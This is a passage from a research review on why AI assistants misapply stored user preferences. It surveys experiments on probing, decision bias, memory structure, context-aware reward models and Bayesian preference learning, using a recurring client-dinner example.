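where βₖ is the weight on the feature and β_price is the weight on price, which is normally negative. They compared the results with estimates for people from a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel. Access to the club did the most to widen or narrow the overall gap between the models and people:

| What the model knew about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
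|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$721 | HK$437 |
| Three past choices of the more expensive room | about HK$12,000 | about HK$11,500 | about HK$7,500 | – |
| On a business trip, with the company paying | HK$9,746 | HK$12,730 | HK$14,162 | HK$513 |

No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the largest figures show that the models had almost stopped weighing price against the club, and aren't realistic sums. Part of the starting gap also came from the prompt's lengthy description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails. Removing that description cut Llama's figure from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

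The models came closest to the human averages when given three past choices of the cheaper room. Reusens and colleagues explain that the models had been overspending, so a push toward cheap rooms moved them toward those averages. This doesn't show that the models understood thrifty users better, because someone who keeps taking the cheaper room may well value the club less than the average guest does.

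A label describing the user could have an even cruder effect than a record of past choices. When the prompt described the user as a student traveling on a tight budget, Gemini 3 Pro always chose the cheapest room, and the other two models did so more than 95% of the time. Adding three cheap past choices to the student label made Llama's valuations more moderate, but adding three expensive ones for the business traveler generally made the models more extreme.

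Three expensive choices don't establish that a user likes spending money. The user may have wanted the view or the club each time and accepted the price. The models' response is still hard to reconcile with HorizonBench, where they changed too little after an event. The difference may be that the past hotel choices had the same form as the new one, so a model could continue the pattern. HorizonBench required it to infer how a new job would change someone's taste in conversation. The client's three lunches are more like the hotel bookings, so an assistant is more likely to infer too much from them than too little.

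## Where the judgement fails inside the model

When an assistant books the steakhouse for a dinner with a vegetarian guest, the booking doesn't show what went wrong. The model may not have worked out that the client's taste was irrelevant to this dinner, or it may have worked that out and booked the steakhouse anyway. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by measuring three stages separately:

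- Knowing: the model's internal state contains the information that a preference does or doesn't apply.
- Deciding: the model labels the preference "Apply" or "Suppress".
- Generating: the model writes a reply that follows the label.

The study tested four open models with between 8 and 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior. The test cases were the formal letters from BenchPreS and the everyday requests from RPEval. The study uses "suppress" for any preference that should stay out of the reply, so it doesn't distinguish between setting a preference aside and overriding it.

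### The right label and the wrong reply

Jang and colleagues first had each model label the preferences and write the reply as two separate tasks. GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for leakage, meaning how much they reflected preferences that should have been left out. It also scored them for fulfillment, meaning how much they reflected preferences that belonged.

Gemma-4-31B-it, the largest of the four models, correctly labeled 99% of the preferences it should have suppressed in BenchPreS, but its replies averaged 9.44 out of 10 for leakage. It could identify jokes and emojis as inappropriate in a letter to a loan officer, but its letters still included that sort of thing.

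But the two tasks used different prompts. The labeling prompt described "Suppress" as covering preferences that conflict with the norms of the context, while the writing prompt instructed the model to use the stored preferences and consider which were relevant. Wording can greatly affect the results, as Yoon and colleagues found when they added an instruction to be selective. The contrast therefore shows that Gemma could make the judgment, but it doesn't explain why its letters didn't reflect it.

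### Reading the model's internal state

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or part of a word in the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total. If it predicts well on new cases, the hidden states contain the relevant information in an easily readable form.

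Jang and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from the labeling task and tested them on hidden states from the writing task. They measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two labels. For the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, AUC reached 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and the other models gave similar results. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, AUC fell to about 0.5, as expected. Evidently, the hidden states still contained information about which preferences applied when the models were instructed to write a reply.

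A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Jang and colleagues found no consistent link between a probe's confidence and whether the model behaved correctly. The probe may also detect something simpler than whether a preference applies. Every recipient in BenchPreS is formal, so a probe could do well there by learning that jokes and nicknames are usually unsuitable, whoever the letter is for. The researchers never used the same wording of a preference in both the training and test cases, but that wouldn't prevent this. PairPref would be a stricter test, because it pairs a situation where each preference applies with one where it doesn't.

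### Asking for a decision and an answer

Jang and colleagues then used a combined prompt, in which the model had to label every preference and write a reply that followed its labels. Using a preference it had labeled "Suppress" was an error in the writing, while using one it had wrongly labeled "Apply" was an error in the decision.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model more often followed a wrong decision than failed to follow a correct one. In 10 combinations, the models also recognized fewer of the preferences they should suppress than they did when labeling was their only task. The table shows the BenchPreS results, including those from a later trial in which the model chose its labels in a separate call.

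| Model | Correct "Suppress" labels, labeling only | Leakage, writing only | Correct "Suppress" labels, combined prompt | Leakage, combined prompt | Leakage, labels from a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 9.33 | 19% | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 9.04 | 66% | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 | 77% | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 99% | 9.44 | 90% | 1.83 | 1.06 |

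The smallest model's results fit Jang and colleagues' conclusion that the failure is in the decision. When the model also had to write a reply, it labeled nearly everything "Apply", and its replies followed those labels.

Wrong decisions explain Gemma's leakage less well. Labeling the preferences first cut its leakage from 9.44 to 1.83, even though 10% of its "Suppress" decisions were wrong. If wrong decisions had caused the original leakage, Gemma should have made far more of them. More likely, it didn't decide about each preference at all when it wrote the letter without labeling them first. With the combined prompt, Gemma also suppressed more of the preferences that belonged, and its fulfillment score fell from 8.23 to 6.81.

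More reasoning didn't help by itself. GPT-OSS-20B's leakage on BenchPreS was 8.04 at its lowest reasoning setting and 8.06 at its highest. Telling a reasoning model to label the preferences while it reasoned helped more. This reduced Gemma's leakage in thinking mode from 9.57 to 5.08, although wrong decisions were still the most common error.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human decisions, separates two causes of error. One is low sensitivity, which means the detector is poor at telling two cases apart. The other is bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the case. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast. If the sensor is good but the trigger is set too low, the problem is bias, and raising the trigger fixes it. If the sensor can't tell toast from a fire, the problem is sensitivity, and raising the trigger will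 make the alarm miss fires too.

Here, a hit is an "Apply" label for a preference that applies, and a false alarm is an "Apply" label for one that doesn't. A bias toward "Apply" raises both, while a loss of sensitivity tends to raise false alarms and lower hits.

Counts of labels don't separate these causes cleanly, so Jang and colleagues developed a method called ABIDE, which uses the probabilities behind each label:

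s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

The decision score s is positive when the model finds "Apply" more probable. Adding 1 to it multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 2.7. To compare two prompts, the researchers calculated

bias shift = ½ · (Δ_A + Δ_S)  
AUC = P(s_A > s_S) + ½ · P(s_A = s_S)

Δ_A is the change in the average score of preferences that apply, and Δ_S is the change for preferences that don't. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen preference that applies has a higher score, s_A, than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, s_S, with ties counting as half. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it.

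Take four notes about the client, with invented scores for the dinner:

| Note | Does it apply? | Score, labeling only | Score with added bias | Score with lost sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a nut allergy | Yes | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| Likes a quiet table | Yes | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Likes the steakhouse | No | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Wants the bill quickly | No | −3 | −1 | −1 |

When the model only labels the four notes, it labels them all correctly. The added bias raises every score by 2, so the model wrongly applies the note about the steakhouse. But the two notes that apply still score higher than the two that don't, so AUC stays at 1. Subtracting 2 from each score restores the correct labels.

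When the model loses sensitivity, it makes the same mistake about the steakhouse and also leaves out the quiet table. The bias shift is only −0.25, but AUC has fallen to 0.5. Subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the steakhouse and the allergy now have the same score.

### What the instruction to answer changed

For this measurement, the researchers matched the prompts much more closely. Each model labeled the preferences under three prompts that differed only in what the model had to do next: nothing, write "Task completed", or write a personalized reply. They recorded the scores before the model reached that step, and filled in the correct labels for earlier preferences so that one mistake couldn't lead to another.

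The instruction to write a reply raised the scores in all 12 combinations, by 0.30 to 5.17. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, the increase of 3.03 multiplied the odds of "Apply" by about 21. The instruction to write "Task completed" changed the scores by between −1.07 and +0.19.

Further checks on Ministral-3-14B suggest that the wording wasn't the main cause. A shorter instruction to reply, without the words "Apply" and "Suppress", still raised the scores by 0.89 on average, compared with 1.51 for the full instruction. Replacing the reply with an arithmetic problem raised them by 0.47, so some of the effect may come from having any demanding second task.

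AUC changed much less, from −0.068 to +0.022, and 11 of the 12 changes were within the margins the researchers had set for noise. They conclude that the instruction adds bias and leaves sensitivity intact. A small loss of sensitivity is still possible, since AUC fell in nine combinations and some of the margins were wide.

### Subtracting one number

If the instruction adds a roughly constant amount to the scores, subtracting that amount should improve the labels. Jang and colleagues estimated the bias shift for each model and dataset from a fifth of the cases. They then subtracted this number, λ, each time the model chose a label:

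corrected score = s − λ

On BenchPreS, the share of correct "Suppress" labels rose from 15% to 71% for Ministral-3-8B, from 62% to 85% for Ministral-3-14B, from 80% to 92% for Qwen and from 86% to 95% for Gemma. The next table shows results on RPEval's explicitly stated preferences before and after the correction.

| Model | Correct "Suppress" labels | Correct "Apply" labels | Leakage | Fulfillment |
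|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 55% → 70% | 66% → 63% | 5.37 → 4.94 | 6.51 → 6.81 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 66% → 76% | 89% → 84% | 5.05 → 4.72 | 6.99 → 7.26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73% → 79% | 98% → 95% | 5.37 → 5.03 | 8.00 → 8.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 75% → 75% | 99% → 99% | 4.68 → 4.68 | 8.16 → 8.16 |

Three models gained more correct "Suppress" labels than they lost correct "Apply" labels, but their replies improved only slightly. Some preferences also matter more than others. If the lost "Apply" labels included the client's nut allergy, the correction would have made the assistant more dangerous, even with a better average score.

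Another way to avoid the bias is to have the model label the preferences in a separate call, before it receives any instruction to reply. A second prompt then supplies those labels for writing the reply. This worked very well on BenchPreS, where Gemma's leakage fell to 1.06 and its fulfillment score stayed at 8.22. On RPEval, leakage remained between 4.47 and 6.22, and in three of eight combinations it was higher than with the combined prompt. The models were generally worse at labeling RPEval's unsuitable preferences even when labeling was their only task, so bias can't be the only problem there.

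A similar fault appears in a task unrelated to preferences. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, and moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. They also give a reason for caution about probes, which is that when models wrote free-form answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

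### Recalling a preference and acting on it

A model can also recall a preference and fail to use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. Each preference appeared in three versions of the user's past conversations. For example, a user with a pollen allergy might state it outright in the first version, ask for help with an email that mentions sneezing and meeting at a tea house instead of the park in the second, and describe watery eyes on windy days and ask for tablets that won't make them sleepy in the third.

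Each system then took two tests in separate sessions. The "Know" test asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test made a request to which the preference was relevant, such as suggesting a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. From the results, Feng and colleagues calculated

utilization rate = preferences recalled and acted on ÷ preferences recalled

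In this table, all figures are percentages, and the last column is an average over the three versions.

| System | Recalled, stated outright | Recalled, mentioned in passing | Recalled, implied | Utilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 99.3 | 49.0 | 80.4 | about two-thirds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 99.5 | 56.1 | 80.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 37.2 | 60.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
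| GPT-4o-mini with the Mem0 memory system | 97.7 | 30.9 | 52.3 | 54.6 |

Systems had more trouble recalling a fact the user mentioned in passing than one they had to infer, probably because the conversation was about something else. Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, more than tripled GPT-4o-mini's utilization rate, possibly because a short note is easier to act on than a long history.

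The scoring makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. A reply passed the Act test only if it reflected the preference in a way that the same model's reply without memory did not. If both replies suggested an indoor picnic, the reply with memory failed.

Feng and colleagues warn that health preferences had the lowest utilization rates, which was true of GPT-4o but not of the two strongest models. GPT-4o used 15.5% of the health preferences it recalled and 34.4% of the neutral ones, such as enjoying a quiet cup of tea. Claude 4.6 Sonnet used 71.3% of health preferences and 57.1% of neutral ones, and Gemini 3.1 Flash used 61.8% and 51.6%.

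To find out where the failures came from, the researchers reran all 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it, first with the relevant conversation in the prompt and then with a plain statement of the preference. In 30.7% of cases, the model followed the preference once it had the conversation, so the memory system had failed to retrieve the information it needed. In another 53.0%, the model followed the preference only when it was stated plainly, so it had failed to extract the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, the model didn't follow the preference even when it was stated plainly.

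"Knowing" therefore means something different in each study. Jang and colleagues use it to mean that information is present in the model's internal state as it handles the request. In Feng and colleagues' study, a system knows a fact if it can answer a direct question about it in another session, even though the fact may be missing or buried when the user plans a picnic.

### Comparing the explanations

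A general bias toward using preferences can't explain both sets of results, because the picnic planner used too few. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Jang and colleagues told the models to use the stored preferences, many of which appeared as short statements. Feng and colleagues told the model only to be helpful, and it had to connect pollen with a picnic itself. Subtracting a number from every "Apply" score would not help the model make that connection, and could make it overlook the allergy more often.

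Lu and colleagues suggest that models treat a stored preference as a requirement to satisfy. If so, general step-by-step reasoning won't necessarily help, but first checking whether the preference applies may. Jang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. A larger reasoning budget made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, while labeling the preferences during reasoning roughly halved Gemma's leakage.

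Yoon and colleagues similarly argue that models treat preferences as rules that apply everywhere, perhaps because training rewards following them and rarely teaches when to leave one out. Under their standard prompt, models misapplied preferences more often when they reasoned. But when the prompt said to leave out unsuitable preferences, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better than the ordinary version. Reasoning seems to make a model pursue whatever aim the prompt suggests.

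This view is compatible with a bias toward "Apply". The decision score measures how far an instruction moves the model, and the model may move because it treats preferences as requirements. But the requirement view explains workarounds better than the bias does, such as Claude Opus 5's advice in PairPref to skip the cheap coffee and walk to another shop.

Hu and colleagues put more weight on the extra attention that models give to memories. They also found that memory systems retrieved many notes even for unrelated questions. This retrieval may well contribute to the problem, but in Jang and colleagues' experiment the scores changed even though the notes and the request stayed the same.

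*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes a more general view, in which writing is a "lossy channel" that distorts or drops information from the model's internal state. If the loss occurred before the model chose its labels, AUC should have fallen, but it barely did. Information could still disappear later, while the model writes the reply.

A bias can also point the other way. According to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982 in a model whose answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two figures aren't on the same scale. A model could rank almost every case correctly and still fail to flag half the dangerous ones because its threshold for a warning is too high.

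### Whether the largest models fail the same way

Jang and colleagues measured decision scores only in models of up to 31 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the most capable assistants. The gap between selecting and writing replies in PairPref looks similar, but it doesn't show whether the larger models decided wrongly or failed to follow a correct decision.

Researchers could measure the decision scores directly in a much larger open model. For a closed model, without access to the necessary probabilities, they could run the three matched prompts many times and count the labels. If the instruction to reply raised both hits and false alarms, that would suggest bias. If hits fell while false alarms rose, the model would probably be losing sensitivity. PairPref's paired cases would also suit this test.

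A further test would give the model its own label from a separate call and then ask for the reply. If Claude Opus 5 labeled the coffee preference "Suppress" and then recommended the cheap coffee, its usual mistake would come from deciding whether to use the preference. If it still sent the user to another shop, the mistake would come from writing the reply. Lu and colleagues also propose having a model draft one reply that uses the preference and one that doesn't, then choose between them. If the model can't write a good reply without the preference, a better threshold for choosing won't be enough.

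## Trials of remedies

The simplest remedies make a model more reluctant to use any preference. Lu and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, and Jang and colleagues applied a correction to decision scores. Both methods reduced misuse but also made models leave out some preferences that applied. A better remedy would let the assistant ignore only the preferences that don't apply, such as dropping a preference for a steakhouse while still accounting for a nut allergy.

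The steakhouse may be wrong for the dinner for four main reasons. The client may have liked it only for working lunches, something else may matter more tonight, the client's taste may have changed, or the guest may have needs that the client never mentioned. Each remedy below addresses some of these reasons better than others.

### Storing preferences with their scope

Many of the standing instructions that Moghe and colleagues tested in 2023 included a condition. One user wanted American Airlines for any flight, and economy seats when flying with American. The second instruction applies only if the first does, so software that looks for instructions resembling the request can easily miss it.

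GPT-4 produced exactly the right commands 42.0% of the time when it saw the user's whole list of instructions, and 44.7% when it first selected the relevant ones in a separate step. Adding a second pass to find instructions it had missed raised accuracy to 46.0%, the best result without supplying the correct instructions. Supplying them gave 58.5%, while selecting instructions by the words they shared with the request gave 11.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 did worse with a separate selection step (24.7%) than with the whole list (32.0%), so the step helps only if the model is good at selecting.

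When a stored instruction conflicted with the current request, GPT-4 was right 35.0% of the time with the whole list of stored instructions and 34.4% after two rounds of selection. It was right 70.2% of the time when given the correct instructions. Attaching a condition to a stored preference is therefore of limited use unless the model also checks that condition against the request.

Software that condenses a conversation into notes also has to keep the condition. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, built a movie-ticket assistant that stores each preference with a description, a strength ("hard" or "soft") and the stages of the booking where it matters, such as choosing the theater or the seat. If a preference depends on a choice at another stage, the description must include that condition, because "Dropping it turns a conditional preference into an unconditional one." In one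 scenario, the user wants a show between 4 and 9 p.m. on Saturday, but a morning show on Sunday. A note that read "wants a morning show" would lead to the wrong showtime on Saturday, much as "likes the steakhouse" could lead to the wrong restaurant for the client's dinner.

The assistant also doesn't store a preference when the user only picks from a few options it has offered. Under that rule, if the user chose three lunches from a shortlist, the assistant would make no note. This would prevent a false note about steak, but it would also miss a true one if the client does love steak.

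In the trial, 33 students booked tickets with this assistant and with an ordinary one that could see the whole conversation and the same information about films and theaters. They used each by text and by voice. The average booking left 0.61 hard preferences unmet by text and 0.42 by voice with the ordinary assistant, compared with 0.27 for both with the new assistant. The share of fully correct bookings rose from 61% to 76% by text and from 67% to 76% by voice, but the increases weren't statistically significant.

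The new assistant also had a different screen layout, hid options that broke a hard preference, and sorted or highlighted the rest. The trial therefore can't show how much the rule about conditions contributed, and Lee and colleagues didn't separately measure how accurately the assistant recorded preferences. Participants followed a script and finished each booking in one sitting, so nobody had to apply a preference from an earlier occasion to a new one.

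A note can also leave out whose preference it is and whether it is still true. *Reglos* (2026) describes a personal memory system whose instructions address both problems. The model must not use a preference marked as no longer true, or treat the preferences of friends, family or colleagues as the user's own. The system can also search its memory by time and place, which might help it retrieve the steakhouse visits as weekday lunches near the office. But the instructions work only if the labels are right. If nobody recorded that a colleague picked the steakhouse, or that the client has gone off steak, the model has no basis for discounting the note. Under the same instructions, the model must also prefer replies that use a specific remembered detail about the user, which could favor the steakhouse.

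### Grouping memories by subject

An approach that needs fewer resources leaves the notes as they are and changes how they appear in the prompt. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, had a language model sort each user's notes into 11 categories, such as health, employment, finance and schedule. The assistant then received every note under a category heading instead of in one long list. In a second version, the sorting model could add its own categories, such as "family", and a third version divided each category into subcategories.

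Researchers tested seven models on PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues' test of memory leaks, and tried giving the models only the notes that closely resembled the request.

| How the model received the notes | Change in leakage, in percentage points | Failures to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| One list | – | 23.3% |
| 11 fixed categories | −5.7 | 24.4% |
| Fixed categories plus new ones | −8.8 | 20.7% |
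| Only notes resembling the request | −31.8 | 71.3% |

Among the grouped formats, adding new categories where needed worked best and reduced leakage in all seven models. Leakage fell most in DeepSeek V3.2, from 69% to 55%. The subcategories helped less, reducing leakage by an average of 4.2 points. Filtering by resemblance reduced leakage most, but as in Pulipaka and colleagues' own trial, it made the models miss most of the memories they needed.

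The grouped format with new categories didn't seem to have this side effect. The improvement from 23.3% to 20.7% is small, given that PersistBench has only 100 cases that need a memory. Grouping barely changed how often models agreed with a user's mistaken beliefs, which stayed near 95%.

This method is poorly suited to the client dinner, because the working lunch and the dinner share a subject but differ in occasion. The nut allergy would go under "health", where it might look less relevant to a booking than it is. Hannoon and colleagues found that grouping works best when a note clearly belongs to one category, and that it can fail when a note spans several. They also chose not to use another test, partly because its memories depended heavily on one another, as notes about a real person's meals, health and colleagues probably do.

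### Training on answers that flip with the context

A well-labeled note doesn't help if the model ignores the situation, and the usual training method may encourage this. Developers often use people's choices between replies to train a reward model, which scores possible replies, but those people often don't know who made the request or why. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

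Suppose raters compare a steakhouse with a mixed-menu restaurant for "dinner with a guest", and the request doesn't mention the guest's diet. Of these raters, 70% imagine a guest who eats meat, and they consider the steakhouse better by 1 point. The other 30% imagine a vegetarian and consider the mixed menu better by 6 points. The steakhouse wins 70% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher. But the steakhouse's average advantage is negative:

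0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.1

The reward model learns how often each option wins, but not how much is at stake when it loses. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) notes that this amounts to the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Averaging the points instead would favor the mixed menu, but the model would then recommend it even when the guest loves steak, because a single score that ignores the guest can't be right for both dinners.

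Pitis and colleagues propose splitting the problem into inferring the context and judging the replies in that context. If one context c is the true one, the model's error is at most the sum of two parts:

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Δ_c is how much better one reply is than the other in the true context, a hat over Δ marks the model's estimate, and ĉ is the context the model has inferred. The first part is the error the model would make even if it knew the context. The second is the change in its estimate caused by a wrong guess about the context. For example, an assistant that mistakes the dinner for a working lunch can get the booking wrong even if it knows exactly what suits a vegetarian.

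The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to create "reasonable preference reversal" data for training and testing the first part. Each request comes with two replies and two contexts, and the better reply depends on the context. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, while one about sales and supply chains is better for a business competition. Without the context, a model can only guess, so its expected score is 50%.

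The context was either a direct statement of what the reply should do, such as include facts about nutrition, or a description of the user's situation from which the model had to infer what the reply should do.

| Judge | Correct when told what matters | Correct when told the situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
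| The same Mistral model after training | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97% | 95% |

Before training, every model did worse when it had to infer what mattered from the situation, as the client's assistant must. Training almost removed the difference, though the test examples came from the same process as the training examples. On a separate dataset, where system instructions supplied the context, training raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

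Training was less useful when the context was a guess. GPT-4 generated a plausible context for each request behind 1,000 choices by real chatbot users. With these contexts, the trained model predicted 78.1% of the users' choices, slightly below the original model's 79.3%.

The models also sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate bad replies higher, which should have reversed their judgments. GPT-4 Turbo still chose the ordinarily preferred reply in 39.3% of the chatbot cases, and the trained Mistral model did so in 51.8%.

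Training on reversals may have a side effect that the study didn't measure. In every reversal, the context determines the answer, so the data gives a model little practice with details that shouldn't change it. A model trained this way might ignore the client's nut allergy because the guest is vegetarian.

#### Later reward models

Later work suggests that supplying more context is not enough. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave six reward models a full description of a user's values and preferred style, and none chose the right reply more than 75% of the time. The researchers had selected cases in which the right reply was recognizable from that description.

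*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gives reward models a record of a user's past choices, then reverses some of the choices so that the record implies the opposite preference. A model that had learned the preference from the record should reverse its prediction. The paper finds that the models fail to capture the preferences in these records, and proposes further training at the time of use on the user's choices.

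According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), part of the problem is that choices between pairs contain too little information. The paper proves that adding the time a person takes to choose can make their preferences identifiable, presumably because a quick choice suggests a strong preference. A booking assistant might have these times for choices made in its own app, but it can't get them from a confirmation email. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead uses people's judgments of how an assistant has used its memory.

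*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) reduces the data needed to learn a person's preferences by separating what the person cares about from how much each feature matters in a given context. For example, someone may always put safety before speed, but a robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. A robot that learns the two separately doesn't have to relearn the person's priorities whenever the kitchen changes. With simulated users, this method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many questions about preferences.

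The client dinner fits this pattern well. The client may always want guests to eat properly, and a vegetarian guest makes the menu matter more. But if the client has never hosted a vegetarian, the assistant has to learn from another source that diet affects which menus are suitable.

### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

All this assumes that the assistant has a reasonable idea of what the client likes. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn a person's preferences gradually from a series of choices, and whether training helps.

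In one test, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. The assistant then learns which flight the user chose. This happens five times, and after each round the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without giving feedback. Each of the 624 simulated users has fixed preferences, such as a strong preference for cheap flights and no preference about stops.

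The researchers compared the language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant, a program that starts from what travelers usually want and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible set of preferences after each choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Gemma 2 models did much worse than this program and hardly improved after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds helped. People playing the assistant improved more than the models but also fell well short of the program.

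Qiu and colleagues then trained the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate one of two teachers. The first was given the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The second, the Bayesian program, often made mistakes in the early rounds, yet it was the better teacher. After training on the program's recommendations, Gemma made the same recommendation as the program 80% of the time and picked the user's flight in 71% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

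The likely explanation is that the all-knowing teacher's first recommendations were right for reasons that weren't in the conversation, so Gemma couldn't learn how to reach them, whereas the program's guesses always followed from the choices so far. The researchers checked and rejected two other explanations: that mistakes in the training data help by themselves, and that the program's starting assumptions happened to match Gemma's.

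Training also made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals. Choosing the cheaper of two flights is much stronger evidence of how the user feels about price if the flights differ only in price than if they differ in everything. The original model didn't respond to this difference. An assistant with this skill could give less weight to a lunch where the client had little choice, if it knew what the alternatives were.

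The skill transferred to hotels and to shopping for real products, where nobody had built an ideal program. The trained model's accuracy on these tasks was only modestly lower than on flights, in one case 64% compared with 71%. It still did worse at shopping than a model trained directly on shopping.

It also improved with real people, although their choices were less consistent than those of the simulated users. Thirty sessions began with a person rating their own preferences. Their choices matched these ratings 90% of the time in the first round but only 70% by the fifth. Even the ideal program's accuracy dropped in that round.

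The program is ideal only if its assumptions are true, which is the main limitation for the client dinner. The simulated users never changed their minds, and the flights had no occasion or companion. A model that learned to reason this way about restaurants would become more confident about the steakhouse with every working lunch, and would be just as confident when choosing a place for the dinner. If the client stopped liking steak, old bookings would still count as much as new ones. A better program could include the occasion and allow for changing preferences, and a model could learn to imitate it, but Qiu and colleagues didn't try this.

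### Dropping the least important wish

An assistant may know everything the client wants and still find that no option offers all of it. Kurmaz (2026) studied this problem in *AWARE-US* with 122 car searches. In each, the buyer has two or four wishes, such as a maximum price or a minimum model year, and no car satisfies them all. A short description of the buyer hints at which wishes matter most. The agent asks about the wishes, finds that the search returns nothing, drops the least important wish and recommends a car.

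Kurmaz compared three ways for a language model to estimate importance:

- Local weighting scores each wish from the buyer's answer to the question about it.
- Global weighting scores all the wishes together after the conversation.
- Pairwise ranking compares the wishes two at a time, then ranks them by the number of comparisons they win.

Two other methods ignore how important each wish is. The greedy method drops the wish whose removal leaves the fewest cars, but at least one. The solver-based method looks for a logical conflict among the wishes and repairs it. The table shows the results for the model Qwen3-8B when the buyer had four wishes.

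| Method | Right wish, only one would work | Right car, only one would work | Right wish, any would work | Right car, any would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Global weighting | 65.9% | 24.4% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Pairwise ranking | 48.8% | 17.1% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Greedy | 43.9% | 19.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Solver-based | 14.6% | 4.9% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

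The last two columns are the better test of judgment, because dropping any of the four wishes would have produced some cars. Picking a wish at random would be right 25% of the time. Local weighting was right about twice as often, while the methods that ignored importance did worse. Local weighting was also best at finding the right car afterwards. Several cars usually remain after the agent drops a wish, so it needs good estimates of the other wishes' importance to choose among them.

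As a side effect, local weighting often dropped a wish and still found nothing. This happened in 34.1% of searches where only one wish would work. Falling back on the greedy method solved this, though that method doesn't account for what the buyer cares about. Training Qwen3-8B on examples raised its success rate at finding the right car from 36% to 48% with local weighting and from 28% to 36% with global weighting. The test set had only about 25 searches, so these gains amount to two or three cars.

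This method is designed to override preferences. If no restaurant nearby is quiet and offers both steak and proper vegetarian dishes, the assistant can give up the steak, and the client's own words supply the weights that penalty logic needed. But the method can't recognize when a preference doesn't apply. If the client never wanted steak at dinner, the search shouldn't have included it, and giving it a low weight only hides the mistake until another wish has a lower one. Kurmaz's framework also assumes that preferences stay the same throughout the conversation.

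A more serious problem is that some preference always ranks last. A model that scores importance from the client's language might drop the nut allergy if the client mentioned it casually. Lee and colleagues' distinction between hard and soft preferences offers some protection, because their assistant is supposed to suggest a different path when no option meets a hard preference. However, the assistant identifies hard preferences by words such as "must" and "only", which "I'm allergic to nuts" doesn't contain, and it treats unclear cases as soft.

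### Learning when to ask

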